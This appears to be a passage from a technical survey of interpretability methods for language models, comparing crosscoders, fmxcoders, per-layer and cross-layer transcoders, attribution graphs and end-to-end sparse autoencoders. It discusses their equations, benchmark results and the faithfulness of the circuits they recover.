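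### Starting from single-layer latents

If much of a model's computation can't be seen from one layer, a crosscoder should learn latents quite different from those of single-layer SAEs. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) provide some indirect evidence on whether it does in *Gemma Scope 2*. For each Gemma 3 model, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, they trained weakly causal crosscoders on four layers, at 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of the model's depth.

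To save compute, they initialized each crosscoder with latents from single-layer SAEs. Copying the latents directly produced many duplicates because SAEs at different layers had learned roughly the same concepts. They therefore went through the SAEs in order, starting from the earliest layer. For each latent they chose, they excluded the most similar latent in each later SAE, comparing the earlier latent's decoder vector with the later latents' encoder vectors.

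In the crosscoder whose training McDougall and colleagues tracked, the decoder vectors moved away from their starting values but stayed fairly similar to them. The researchers take this as a sign that single-layer latents are good approximations to what the multi-layer model needs to learn. If so, the objection to single-layer SAEs is weaker than it sounds, at least for the residual stream. But a dictionary can also stay near its starting point just because training finds a workable solution nearby. Korznikov's constrained SAEs scored well even with latents that barely moved from random directions. A stricter test would be to train a crosscoder from a random start and then compare it with the SAEs. The chosen layers are also several layers apart, so this experiment gives little evidence about features that neighbouring layers build together.

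### Which layers a latent depends on

Researchers often use the length of a latent's decoder vectors to judge where its feature is present. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, do this with a crosscoder trained on 32 snapshots of a model taken during training, rather than on different layers. They treat decoder length as a direct measure of a feature's strength at each snapshot, and check this with linear probes.

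Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026), in *fmxcoders*, a paper from May 2026, argue that decoder lengths are misleading when the question is whether a latent spans layers. They define two measures. The *norm coherence* of latent $i$ is the total length of its decoder vectors divided by the longest one:

$$c^{\text{n}}_i = \frac{\sum_{\ell} \| W^{\ell}_{\text{dec},i} \|}{\max_{\ell} \| W^{\ell}_{\text{dec},i} \|}$$

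With $L$ layers, this is 1 if the latent writes to a single layer and $L$ if it writes equally to all of them. *Functional coherence* measures what the latent reads. The researchers replace one layer's activation with zeros at the crosscoder's input, leave the others as they are, and record the relative change in the latent:

$$S^{\ell}_i = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\left|\frac{z_i(x) - z_i(x \text{ without layer } \ell)}{z_i(x) + \epsilon}\right|\right], \qquad c^{\text{f}}_i = \frac{\sum_{\ell} S^{\ell}_i}{\max_{\ell} S^{\ell}_i}$$

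Here $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose a latent has decoder vectors of equal length for four layers, so its norm coherence is 4. Hiding the layers one at a time lowers its activation by 0%, 10%, 90% and 0%. Its functional coherence is (0.1 + 0.9) / 0.9, or about 1.1, because nearly all of its activation depends on one layer.

Standard crosscoders on eight middle layers of Pythia-410M had an average norm coherence above 7 but an average functional coherence of about 2, out of a maximum of 8 for both. Demou and colleagues conclude that standard crosscoders largely fail to learn cross-layer features.

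That conclusion is too strong for persistent features. If a feature is present at all eight layers, a latent can read it at one layer and reconstruct it at the others. The latent would have a high norm coherence and a functional coherence of 1, and it would describe the feature correctly. Every latent of a weakly causal crosscoder has a functional coherence of 1, since it reads only one layer by design. So decoder lengths can show where a feature is present even if they don't show which layers the latent depends on.

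Low functional coherence would be a more serious problem for features that no single layer carries. In the example with $f$ and $g$, hiding either MLP's output halves the latent for web addresses, so its functional coherence is 2, the maximum for two layers. But Demou and colleagues trained on the residual stream, where the contributions of earlier layers have already been added together. A latent there could read a feature from a single later layer even if several layers had computed it jointly, so functional coherence measured on the residual stream can't be used to estimate how common cross-layer superposition is.

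### Sharing weights and hiding layers

Demou and colleagues propose two changes, which give the fmxcoder (factorised masked crosscoder) its name. The first links the weights for different layers. In a standard crosscoder for Pythia-410M, with 1,024 dimensions, 16,384 latents and 8 layers, the encoder has about 134 million independent weights. In an fmxcoder, the weight for coordinate $j$, latent $i$ and layer $\ell$ comes from three smaller matrices:

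$$E_{j,i,\ell} = \text{Tr}\left(A_j\, B_i\, C_\ell\right)$$

where the trace, Tr, is the sum of the diagonal entries. The decoder has the same form. All latents share the matrices $A_j$ and $C_\ell$, so a change to $C_3$ affects how every latent reads layer 3. The paper calls this a low-rank factorisation, because the sizes of the matrices limit which sets of weights are possible.

At the size used for the main results, the shared matrices restrict the weights only loosely. Each latent has 302 × 27 = 8,154 parameters of its own, compared with 8 × 1,024 = 8,192 in a standard crosscoder. Smaller matrices, which restrict the weights more, made reconstruction and probing worse and had no effect on functional coherence. The benefit may come more from how the shared matrices guide training than from restricting which dictionaries can be learned.

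The other change is masking, which gives each layer's activation a 5% chance of being replaced with zeros for a given token during training. The fmxcoder is still trained to reconstruct the original activations of all eight layers. About a third of tokens have at least one layer masked. Neither change raised functional coherence alone, but together they roughly doubled it. More masking raised it further, to about 4 with a 10% chance per layer.

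### Probing and reconstruction scores

The researchers compared standard crosscoders, fmxcoders with and without masking, and single-layer SAEs on four models. For probing, they chose the latent that best separated two classes and measured, on new examples, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall. The six tasks include recognising professions, news topics, languages and the sentiment of reviews.

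| Model | Dictionary | Squared error | Variance explained | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-Small | SAE | 0.53 | 92.6% | 65.7 |
| | Standard crosscoder | 0.64 | 87.0% | 67.6 |
| | fmxcoder, no masking | 0.32 | 93.6% | 78.3 |
| | fmxcoder, 5% masking | 0.33 | 93.3% | 73.5 |
| Pythia-410M | SAE | 0.03 | 99.2% | 65.0 |
| | Standard crosscoder | 0.05 | 98.6% | 47.4 |
| | fmxcoder, no masking | 0.03 | 99.2% | 74.3 |
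| | fmxcoder, 5% masking | 0.03 | 99.1% | 68.1 |
| Pythia-1.4B | SAE | 0.22 | 97.8% | 64.6 |
| | Standard crosscoder | 0.31 | 96.9% | 47.0 |
| | fmxcoder, no masking | 0.22 | 97.8% | 78.4 |
| | fmxcoder, 5% masking | 0.23 | 97.7% | 71.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | SAE | 1.58 | 87.0% | 64.8 |
| | Standard crosscoder | 3.29 | 78.1% | 51.2 |
| | fmxcoder, no masking | 2.03 | 86.3% | 81.9 |
| | fmxcoder, 5% masking | 2.07 | 86.1% | 73.0 |

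Standard crosscoders reconstructed activations worse than SAEs did on every model. In probing, they trailed the SAEs by 13 to 18 points on three models but were slightly ahead on GPT2-Small. That lead comes from one task, recognising languages, where the crosscoder scored 85 and the SAE 67. Without that task, the crosscoder would be about one point behind.

The crosscoders' poor reconstruction is partly due to how few latents they could use. All the crosscoders kept an average of 64 active latents per token for all eight layers together. The shared training settings suggest that each SAE kept 64 for its single layer, which would have made reconstruction much easier. But the fmxcoders had the same limit as the standard crosscoders, and their error was roughly 25–50% lower. They matched or beat the SAEs on three models and came fairly close on Gemma.

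The fmxcoders without masking had the best probing F1 scores on all four models, but on Pythia-410M their latents were no more functionally coherent than those of standard crosscoders. Masking raised coherence and lowered F1 by 5 to 9 points. Better probing scores are therefore not evidence that the latents span layers.

Demou and colleagues also tried a simpler factorisation. Without masking, it scored 74 to 79, well above the SAEs. With masking, it scored only about one point above them on the two Pythia models and Gemma.

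The F1 scores also need some caution, because a classifier that labels every example as positive gets an F1 of 67 when two classes are equally common. Scores in the mid-60s may therefore mean very little, and the SAEs may be a weak baseline.

### What masking rewards

High functional coherence after masking could mean that the fmxcoder has found features that span layers, or that training has made its latents read more layers than necessary. Suppose a feature has strength 1 at all eight layers. A latent that reads it at one layer loses it on the 5% of tokens where that layer is masked, for an average squared error of 0.05. A latent that takes an eighth of its value from each layer loses an eighth when one layer is masked, and its average squared error is about 0.008. Masking therefore favors the second latent, although both represent the feature equally well when no layer is masked.

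This only works if the information is available at several layers, so high functional coherence is evidence of real redundancy in the activations. But any feature that persists across layers has this redundancy, and the model may still use it at only one layer. The metric also masks layers in the same way as training does, so training optimises for it almost directly. The increase in coherence is not quite automatic, since masking had little effect without the factorisation. Demou and colleagues think this is because independent weights give a latent no way to extend to layers it doesn't already use.

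Demou and colleagues have some evidence that functionally coherent latents are more meaningful. In a masked fmxcoder for Gemma, latents with a functional coherence near 7 responded to US states and cities, words for negative emotions, or verbs such as "lobbying" and "pleaded". Latents with a functional coherence of 1 responded to digits, closing brackets or fragments of words. Both kinds had a norm coherence between 5.5 and 7.4. The researchers chose these examples from the two extremes, so the examples don't show how strong the relationship is in between.

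They also asked GPT-4o-mini to classify latents as semantic (sharing a meaning) or surface-level (sharing a grammatical or typographic pattern). Masked fmxcoders had 1,195 to 3,319 semantic latents, out of 16,384, while standard crosscoders had 128 to 405. But this comparison left out fmxcoders without masking. Given their probing scores, the factorisation may account for much of the gain. The researchers acknowledge that GPT-4o-mini is not always reliable at distinguishing semantic from surface-level latents.

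None of these evaluations changes the language model's activations to see whether later layers use a latent, so they can't show that a coherent latent is a feature of the model. Testing the method on a small model with known features, some present at one layer and others at many, would help to distinguish the features it discovers from those it imposes.

Each main result also comes from a single training run. The gains from factorisation are large and appear on four models, so different random seeds probably wouldn't erase them, but tuning might explain part of the gap. *Open Source Replication of Anthropic's Crosscoder paper for model-diffing* mentions that training cross-layer crosscoders was quite sensitive to the initial length of the decoder vectors. That project replicated Anthropic's comparison of two models, and the fmxcoder results don't seem to have been independently replicated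 yet.

### Latents that interact inside an MLP

Even latents that correctly span layers may not be separate parts of the computation. Suppose a neuron computes $\text{ReLU}(u_1 + u_2 - 1)$ from two latents. The neuron outputs 0 if one latent is 1 and the other is 0, but it outputs 1 if both are 1. Studying one latent at a time would miss the neuron's effect.

*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes measurements of this in a small model trained on children's stories. The researchers trained an acausal crosscoder on 17 sites before and after the model's attention and MLP layers. On average across tokens and MLP neurons, the latent with the largest effect on a neuron's input accounted for only 30% of the total effect. In one middle layer, keeping only this latent at each neuron preserved 10% of the performance that the full reconstruction recovered.

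They then added a penalty on all contributions to a neuron except the largest, calculated from the MLP's input weights. This raised the largest latent's share from 30% to 60% with essentially no increase in reconstruction error. In a crosscoder trained with a moderate penalty, the largest latents alone preserved 63% of the performance instead of 10%. The penalty rewards the same property that the test measures, so the new latents aren't necessarily closer to the model's own features. Still, the experiment shows that two crosscoders can reconstruct a model's activations almost equally well but differ greatly in how simply the model's MLPs use their latents. Reconstructing more layers wasn't enough to determine which crosscoder to prefer, and the penalty that separated them required the model's weights.

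## Predicting later layers' outputs with transcoders

SAEs and crosscoders learn to reconstruct activations. A transcoder instead predicts an MLP's output from its input, so its latents approximate the MLP's computation. This makes transcoders a natural tool for studying multi-step circuits, where a later layer's weights implement a step.

### Linking latents across an MLP

Suppose one SAE is trained on the residual stream before an MLP and another on the MLP's output. How strongly a latent in the first affects a latent in the second depends on the input, because the first latent's direction usually feeds into very many neurons, each neuron applies a nonlinear function to its combined input, and the second latent depends on a combination of the results. For example, if a neuron computes $\text{ReLU}(u - v)$, raising $u$ from 1 to 2 adds 1 to its output when $v$ is 0 and nothing when $v$ is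 3. To deal with this, Marks and colleagues re-estimate the effects for each pair of prompts in their sparse feature circuits.

*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) describes a way to get links that hold for every input. A transcoder has the same kind of encoder and decoder as an SAE and differs only in its training target.

A latent $i$ in one layer's transcoder writes along its decoder direction $d_i$, and a latent $j$ in a later layer's transcoder reads with its encoder vector $e_j$. Ignoring attention and normalisation, latent $i$ with activation $z_i$ adds $z_i\,(d_i \cdot e_j)$ to latent $j$'s value before its ReLU. The dot product is the same for every input, so if it is 0.6 and $z_i$ is 5, the contribution is always 3.

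Readable links are of little use if the latents are hard to interpret. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) reports that skip transcoders, which add a direct linear path from input to output, offer a better trade-off than SAEs between interpretability and preserving the model's predictions.

A transcoder can also predict an MLP's output correctly while computing it differently. A note in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's series of interpretability articles, discusses a small network that computes absolute values as $\text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x)$ in each coordinate. The network uses three active neurons for the vector (1, −1, 1). If that vector is very common in the training data, a transcoder could lower its sparsity penalty by using a single latent that activates on the whole vector and outputs (1, 1, 1).

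The difference appears when the input changes slightly. If the first coordinate rises to 1.3, the network's output becomes (1.3, 1, 1). A latent that averages the three matching coordinates would rise to 1.1 and give (1.1, 1.1, 1.1). *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, mentions a proposed remedy called Jacobian matching, which adds a penalty to the training loss when the transcoder's derivatives differ from the model's.

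### Latents that write to several layers

With a separate transcoder for every MLP, known as per-layer transcoders (PLTs), a feature that several layers build or repeat still needs a latent in each of them. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, therefore used a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), in which a latent reads the stream at one layer and writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If $x^\ell$ is the stream that the MLP at layer $\ell$ receives and $y^\ell$ is the MLP's output, then

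$$z^\ell = \text{JumpReLU}\left(W^\ell_{\text{enc}}\, x^\ell\right), \qquad \hat{y}^\ell = \sum_{k \le \ell} W^{k \to \ell}_{\text{dec}}\, z^k$$

Keeping only the term $k = \ell$ gives a set of PLTs. The CLT trains all layers together on the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_\ell \left\| \hat{y}^\ell - y^\ell \right\|^2 + \lambda \sum_\ell \sum_i \tanh\left( c\, \left\| W^\ell_{\text{dec},i} \right\| z^\ell_i \right)$$

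where $W^\ell_{\text{dec},i}$ is all of latent $i$'s decoder vectors joined into one long vector, and $c$ is a constant. The tanh function rises from 0 and levels off at 1, so the penalty roughly counts active latents.

In the earlier example with $f + g$ and $f - g$, a CLT can use the same two latents as a crosscoder. Both latents can read the residual stream before layer 5, which already contains the information needed to compute $f$ and $g$.

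Cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) take a lot of compute to train because each layer's latents need a separate decoder for that layer and every later one. For a 26-layer model, a CLT has 351 decoder matrices, compared with 26 for a set of per-layer transcoders (PLTs). Ameisen and colleagues estimated that training a CLT with 5 million latents on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model would take about 3,800 hours on an H100 GPU. They still found CLTs at least as good as PLTs for the same training compute, because CLTs needed far fewer latents.

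Other groups have since made CLTs easier to train and use. *CLT-Forge* (2026) describes an open library for training them and mentions an earlier one from the research group EleutherAI. Gemma Scope 2 includes ready-made CLTs. Singhal and Kumar used these in *Believe it or Not* to look for anomalies in a fine-tuned version of Gemma 3 1B. PLTs also remain in use. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) relies on a public set for Qwen 3, Alibaba's family of open models.

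### The replacement model

A replacement model uses the CLT's predictions in place of every MLP's output and leaves attention unchanged. Ameisen and colleagues built one for an 18-layer research model, using a CLT with 10 million latents in total. The replacement model's most likely next token matched the original model's on about 50% of test prompts.

The test left out tokens that the original model got wrong or predicted with more than 80% confidence, so agreement on ordinary text could well be higher. But Barez and colleagues point out that the test used short sequences from the kind of text the CLT was trained on, and that agreement on the top token is only one measure. Errors also build up through the replacement model, because each encoder reads a residual stream that earlier replacements have changed.

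Transcoders that write across layers are not always better replacements. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) reports very similar results for cross-layer and per-layer transcoders in an image model. Both kept performance close to the original when they replaced only late layers, but did worse when they replaced all layers at every position.

To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues use a *local replacement model*. They add each layer's reconstruction error back as a constant, and freeze the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values from the original run. The local model then reproduces the original model's activations and output exactly. This match is no evidence that the CLT is good. The error terms absorb whatever the transcoders fail to capture, as Shi and colleagues note, so the match would be exact even if the CLT predicted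 nothing.

### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph shows how the local replacement model arrives at its output on one prompt. Its nodes are the active latents, the embeddings of the prompt's tokens, the reconstruction errors and the possible output tokens. The strength of the arrow from latent $s$ to latent $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = z_s \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \left(d_s^{\,\ell}\right)^{\!\top} J_{\ell \to \ell_t}\; e_t$$

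where $d_s^{\,\ell}$ is what $s$ writes at layer $\ell$, $e_t$ is the encoder vector of $t$, and $J$ is the linear map by which the residual stream and the frozen attention heads carry a vector from one place to the other. If both latents are at the same token and no attention head is involved, $J$ is the identity. A latent with value 2 that writes at layers 3, 4 and 5, with dot products of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, then has an arrow of strength 2 × (0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2) = 2 to a latent at layer 6.

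The weights of the arrows into a latent add up to its value before its activation function. The full graph may have millions of arrows, so the researchers keep only the nodes and arrows with the most influence on the output. This typically removes about 90% of the nodes and 20% of the explained behaviour. They then manually group latents with similar roles.

One of their prompts is "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with the rest of the acronym, "DAG". In the graph, latents for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" lead to latents that promote the matching first letters, and these lead to a latent that promotes "DAG". Each word also has a direct path to the output.

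The dot products between latents can also be studied without any prompt, but these global connections were mostly hard to interpret. Millions of latents share the residual stream, so two that are never active together can still have a large dot product. Weighting the connections by how often the latents were active together made them clearer, but the ranking then depended heavily on those statistics. So although transcoders provide fixed connections, in practice researchers still need activations to find out which ones matter.

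### What the interventions confirm

Because the graph describes the local replacement model, Ameisen and colleagues tested it by changing latents in the original model. For the prompt 36 + 59, they suppressed Claude 3.5 Haiku's latents for a number ending in 6. The model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added two numbers ending in 9. But when they suppressed the latents for a number ending in 9, it answered 91, not the 92 expected from adding two numbers ending in 6.

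Across 20 prompts, the influence of one latent on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first latent from the original model. This agreement is fairly good, but the tests are more lenient than they look. The researchers often had to push latents to large negative values to change the output, and they usually chose the range of layers where the effect was largest. With attention frozen, the direct effect of one latent on the next is also almost guaranteed to match the graph. The test is more informative about indirect effects, such as whether suppressing A lowers C as well as B when the graph shows A exciting B and B exciting C.

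A broader test compared how the local replacement model and the original model responded to the same disturbance. The two responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later, but the similarity fell over further layers. Results for PLTs were broadly similar, so by this measure CLTs are not clearly more or less faithful than PLTs.

### Seven Copenhagen latents

The clearest advantage of CLTs was shorter graphs. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the average path from the prompt to the answer had 2.3 steps with a CLT and 3.7 with PLTs. The PLT graph contained a path of length seven made up entirely of Copenhagen latents, and the CLT replaced all of them with latents at layer 1.

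Such chains plausibly arise because residual stream vectors tend to get longer with depth, so something written early becomes relatively weaker unless later layers write it again. A CLT can represent all this amplification with one latent. It also avoids the broken chains that arise when one of the PLTs lacks the right latent.

But besides repeating each other, the Copenhagen latents in the PLT graph activated a Denmark latent, and the Copenhagen and Denmark latents then reinforced one another. The CLT graph doesn't show this interaction. Ameisen and colleagues say that if it also occurs in the original model, the CLT is unfaithful here.

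The same problem affects how the researchers intervene on the model. A CLT latent may write to layers 2 and 3 even though, in the original model, what happens at layer 2 causes what happens at layer 3. Adding the latent's direction at both layers while the model runs would then count its effect twice. The researchers therefore fix the MLP outputs over a range of layers in advance, and let the model respond only after that range.

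### Errors and attention

One large part of the computation missing from attribution graphs is whatever the cross-layer transcoder (CLT) fails to reconstruct. The normalised reconstruction error was about 11.5% for the largest CLT on the 18-layer model and 21.7% for the largest on Claude 3.5 Haiku. When a request for malware was written with scrambled spelling and capitals, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, which represent this unreconstructed part, so the researchers could not trace where the model's refusal came from.

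The graph also omits how attention patterns form. It includes the information that a head moves from one token to another, but not why the head attended to the first token. For example, in the induction prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph connects the earlier "Sally" directly to the prediction "Sally". It leaves out the match between the two occurrences of "Aunt", which causes the head to attend to "Sally". PLTs have the same limitation because their graphs also freeze attention.

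A multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended gave an equally uninformative graph. The model answered "B" because of a latent for tokens that follow "(b)". The researchers later found three latents that were active on the correct option and showed through interventions that they were crucial, but had to guess how attention used them.

How strongly a head attends from one token to another depends on a product of the two tokens' vectors, so in principle researchers can attribute the attention to pairs of latents, one at each token. But the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of latents, and the attention experiments of Jermyn and colleagues suggest that several heads may jointly perform a single function.

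Another approach is to change the model so that there is less attention to explain. Barez and colleagues describe work by Draye and colleagues (2026), who fine-tuned a trained language model so that each head attends to only a few tokens, with performance close to the original. This left fewer components between one CLT latent and the next, which made the attribution graphs easier to analyse. Sparser attention doesn't by itself explain why a head attends to particular tokens, however, and the graphs describe the fine-tuned model rather than the original.

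### A network with two known steps

It is hard to tell whether a CLT has dropped a step in a language model, because nobody knows the model's true circuit. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tests this on a small network with hand-set weights. Georg Lange and his co-authors began the project as a one-week research sprint and published it as a forum post, with help from participants in a research programme in autumn 2025. The programme of ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, also lists the work under the same title and abstract.

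The network receives four inputs, each 1 or −1, and computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR is true if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. It has two MLP layers with a residual stream and no attention. Layer 0 has four neurons:

$$e = \text{ReLU}(a - b - 1), \quad f = \text{ReLU}(b - a - 1), \quad g = \text{ReLU}(c - d - 1), \quad h = \text{ReLU}(d - c - 1)$$

If $a$ = 1 and $b$ = −1, then $e$ = 1 and $f$ = 0. If $a$ and $b$ are equal, $e$ and $f$ are both 0. So $e + f$ is 1 when the first XOR is true, and $g + h$ does the same for the second. Layer 1 has one neuron, $i = \text{ReLU}(e + f + g + h - 1)$.

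| a XOR b | c XOR d | $e+f$ | $g+h$ | $i$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| false | false | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| true | false | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| false | true | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| true | true | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each of the nine values has its own direction in the stream, so there is no superposition. The circuit has multiple steps because layer 1 needs layer 0's output to compute $i$.

The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) and a set of per-layer transcoders (PLTs) on all 16 inputs, with 32 latents per layer. Both methods reconstructed the two layers' outputs perfectly. The PLT for layer 1 read only $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$, and was active only when the answer was true, so the PLTs preserved both steps of the computation. The CLT had no live latents in layer 1. Its eight live latents in layer 0 wrote the final answer directly into layer 1's output.

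The eight latents together work as a lookup table. Four correspond to the four input combinations that make the expression true. The other four each detect that one of the XORs is false and cancel the values that should then be absent.

A single layer can do this because the task is so small. In a simplified version of the shortcut, the latent

$$\text{ReLU}\big((a - b) + (c - d) - 3\big)$$

is 1 for the input (1, −1, 1, −1) and 0 for the other 15. Three more latents with the signs of the brackets changed cover the remaining true cases, and the sum of the four always equals $i$.

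One reader suggested checking inputs other than 1 and −1, where the two methods could give different answers. With $a$ = 2, $b$ = −1 and $c$ = $d$ = 1, the original network has $e$ = 2 and therefore $i$ = 1, but all four latents in the simplified shortcut are 0. The reader cared about unfaithful circuits only insofar as they cause wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs. Lange liked the test but thought faithfulness requires more, because two models could multiply all numbers correctly using different circuits, one for repeated addition and the other for the method taught in school.

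Another reader asked whether it matters which circuit the CLT shows if one layer is enough for the task. Lange answered that a CLT is meant to show how the original model solved the task, which it did in two steps. Lange's view seems right for anyone who wants to know, for example, whether a model works out an answer or has memorised it.

### Why skipping a step is cheap

The CLT's loss rewards accurate reconstruction and few active latents, but not keeping intermediate steps. A latent already active in layer 0 can also write to layer 1 while adding little to the loss, whereas activating a new latent in layer 1 adds another sparsity penalty.

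Penalizing the joined decoder length, which is also an option for crosscoders, further reduces the penalty for writing to many layers. If a latent writes equally to $N$ layers, the joined length grows only with $\sqrt{N}$, while the sum of the separate lengths grows with $N$. The researchers considered a penalty on the separate lengths the most promising fix, though they had not yet trained a CLT with it.

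A reader who tried summed lengths while training CLTs for Qwen 3 reported that they barely changed how L0 was spread over the layers. Summed lengths also made decoder lengths vary more, which made the constant $c$ harder to set.

The tanh in the penalty may explain part of this. Suppose $c$ times the latent's value is 1 and each decoder vector has length 1. A latent that writes to one layer has a penalty of $\tanh(1)$ = 0.76. For a latent that writes to four layers, the penalty is $\tanh(2)$ = 0.96 if it uses the length of the joined vectors and $\tanh(4)$ = 1.00 if it uses the sum of their lengths. Four separate latents, each writing to one layer, would have a total penalty of 3.05. Summing the lengths inside the tanh therefore barely reduces the advantage of using one latent that writes to several layers.

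The toy result doesn't follow from sparsity alone, however. The network's own five neurons are sparser than the CLT that the researchers analysed in detail, with an average L0 of 1.25 over the 16 inputs compared with about 2 active latents. The researchers standardised the activations before training, which normally turns an inactive neuron's zero into a negative number that the CLT has to reproduce. This may have changed which solution training favoured. A large language model also has far more than 16 possible inputs, so a lookup table may often need too many latents for training to favour it.

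### Where the active latents are in language models

If CLTs move computation into early latents, they should have more active latents in early layers than PLTs do. The researchers trained both on GPT-2 small, with 10,000 latents per layer and an average of about 12–15 active. In the CLT, layer 0 often had more than three times as many active latents as later layers, and the late layers had especially few. The PLTs, which the researchers had trained jointly in the same way, had a similar number of active latents at every layer, so the structure of the activations alone probably doesn't explain the difference.

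They also compared attribution graphs for several dozen prompts in Gemma 2 2B. With per-layer transcoders, the share of the total contribution to the top output token grew almost evenly with depth. With the cross-layer transcoder, nearly all of the contribution came from layers 0 and 1. Here the two dictionaries came from different projects, so differences in training could explain some of the gap.

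Neither result shows that steps are missing. If a feature forms in layer 0 and later layers only amplify it, a CLT should represent it with one early latent, and both measurements would come out the same.

Later results from a larger model are less lopsided. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained CLTs on Qwen3-8B-Base, which has 36 layers. Their method allows 360 active latents per token and learns during training how to divide them among the layers. The number of active latents per layer peaked at about 14 in layer 16 and fell to 0.9 in the last layer. In a CLT with JumpReLU, the number peaked in the same layer.

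The middle layers were also the hardest to reconstruct, although Barez and colleagues state that middle layers are often easier. With ten latents in every layer, the unexplained variance was above 40% in layers 15–19 and 5–12% in the first few layers. Training therefore mostly put latents where the errors were largest, rather than simply as early as possible.

Layer 3 was an exception, with 13.8 active latents despite its low error. Zhuo and colleagues connect this with the finding by Lange's group that early latents can write to all later layers with little extra penalty. The same mechanism would explain why the last layers need so few latents of their own. Their method doesn't penalize decoder length, and it ranks latents by activation times the length of their joined decoder vectors, so writing to more layers improves a latent's chance of being selected. They compared only different kinds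 of CLT, so the experiment doesn't show how PLTs would have spread their latents across layers.

### Two accounts of a software licence

The two kinds of transcoder can also lead to different explanations of the same behaviour. Lange's group asked how Gemma 2 2B predicts "sell" in the phrase "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell" from the MIT licence, a common open-source software licence.

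In the PLT graph, two groups of late latents produce the answer. One promotes forms of the word "sell", and the other responds to lists of present-tense verbs and promotes more of them. On this account, the model uses its general knowledge of grammar and adds a small memorised correction for the licence. The CLT graph looks like pure memorisation, because the important late latents connect mainly to latents in layers 0 and 1, which respond to particular tokens or are active almost everywhere.

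The verb latents have some independent support. They were active where expected in 11 of 20 new prompts with lists of present-tense verbs, and in none of 20 control prompts. Suppressing them made the model predict "selling" instead of "sell", and had a similar effect on an invented licence. The researchers found no counterpart in the CLT.

One reader thought this case showed only that the CLT had missed one middle-layer feature. Lange replied that the case was meant to show this, because the loss favors CLTs that miss such features. One case can't show how often this happens. The researchers also acknowledge that the true circuit is unknown, so the model might use a lookup table, and the intermediate structure might be an artifact of the PLTs. The steering results make this less likely for the verb latents, because changing them had the predicted effect in the original model. But changing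 a direction can affect a model's output even if the model doesn't normally use that direction, and there is less evidence for the other arrows in the PLT graph.

### Breaking the handoff

The proposed test for a skipped step is to let the earlier layer write to the residual stream as usual, hide its contribution from the later layer, and check whether the behaviour persists.

In the XOR network, hiding $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$ from layer 1 leaves its neuron with $\text{ReLU}(0 - 1) = 0$ for every input, so the network can no longer compute the answer. The layers therefore form a multi-step circuit, and the CLT describes them incorrectly. In the example with $f + g$ and $f - g$, the same intervention leaves the behaviour intact, so one latent for both layers is a fair description. Deleting a layer would not distinguish the two cases, because it damages the behaviour in both.

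A failed test can also mean that the later layer only amplified an existing signal. If layer 6 reads a Copenhagen signal from layer 5 and writes a stronger one, hiding the signal stops the amplification. Lange and his co-authors suggest comparing the directions that the later layer reads and writes, and concluding that it has computed something new if they are nearly at right angles. The distinction is clear in the toy network, but crosscoder results suggest that a feature's direction can change from layer to layer, so the comparison will sometimes be ambiguous. A behaviour may also survive the test because the model has a second route to the same answer.

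The test is harder to run in a language model because the researcher must know which part of the stream to hide, and features there overlap. In the meantime, limiting each latent to the next few layers might prevent the longest shortcuts. In an 80-layer model, with five output layers per latent, this would also reduce the number of decoders from 3,240 to about 400. A latent could still merge steps within those five layers, and the researchers had not tested this limit.

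For now, a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) graph with no latents in the middle layers is weak evidence that those layers computed nothing new. Per-layer transcoders (PLTs) give every layer its own latents, so they can keep a step that a CLT skips. But the researcher has to work out which latents in the longer chain are new steps and which repeat earlier ones.

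## Choosing features by their effect on later layers

A dictionary that reads only one layer's activations can still use information from later layers if those layers help determine what it learns. Such methods help separate two possible faults in an ordinary SAE: it receives only one layer's activations, and it is trained only to reproduce them. If changing the loss is enough to find the features the model uses, reading a single layer is less of a problem than it seems.

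### Training on the model's output

Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, trained SAEs to preserve the model's predictions instead of its activations. In an end-to-end SAE, the reconstruction replaces the original activation and passes through the remaining layers, whose weights stay fixed. If $y$ is the model's usual distribution over next tokens and $\hat{y}$ is the distribution with the SAE inserted, the loss is

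$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{e2e}} = \text{KL}(\hat{y}, y) + \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as they differ more. The decoder directions have length 1, so the sparsity penalty needs no length term.

In the example of Ann's and Bob's ages, model B's later layers use only the difference between the ages. If Ann is 40 and Bob is 35, the SAE can replace (40, 35) with (5, 0). The squared error would be 2,450, but the model's output would not change, so one latent for the difference is enough on this input. In model A, which uses both ages, the same replacement would make the output wrong. The two models have identical activations at this layer, but end-to-end training can give them different dictionaries.

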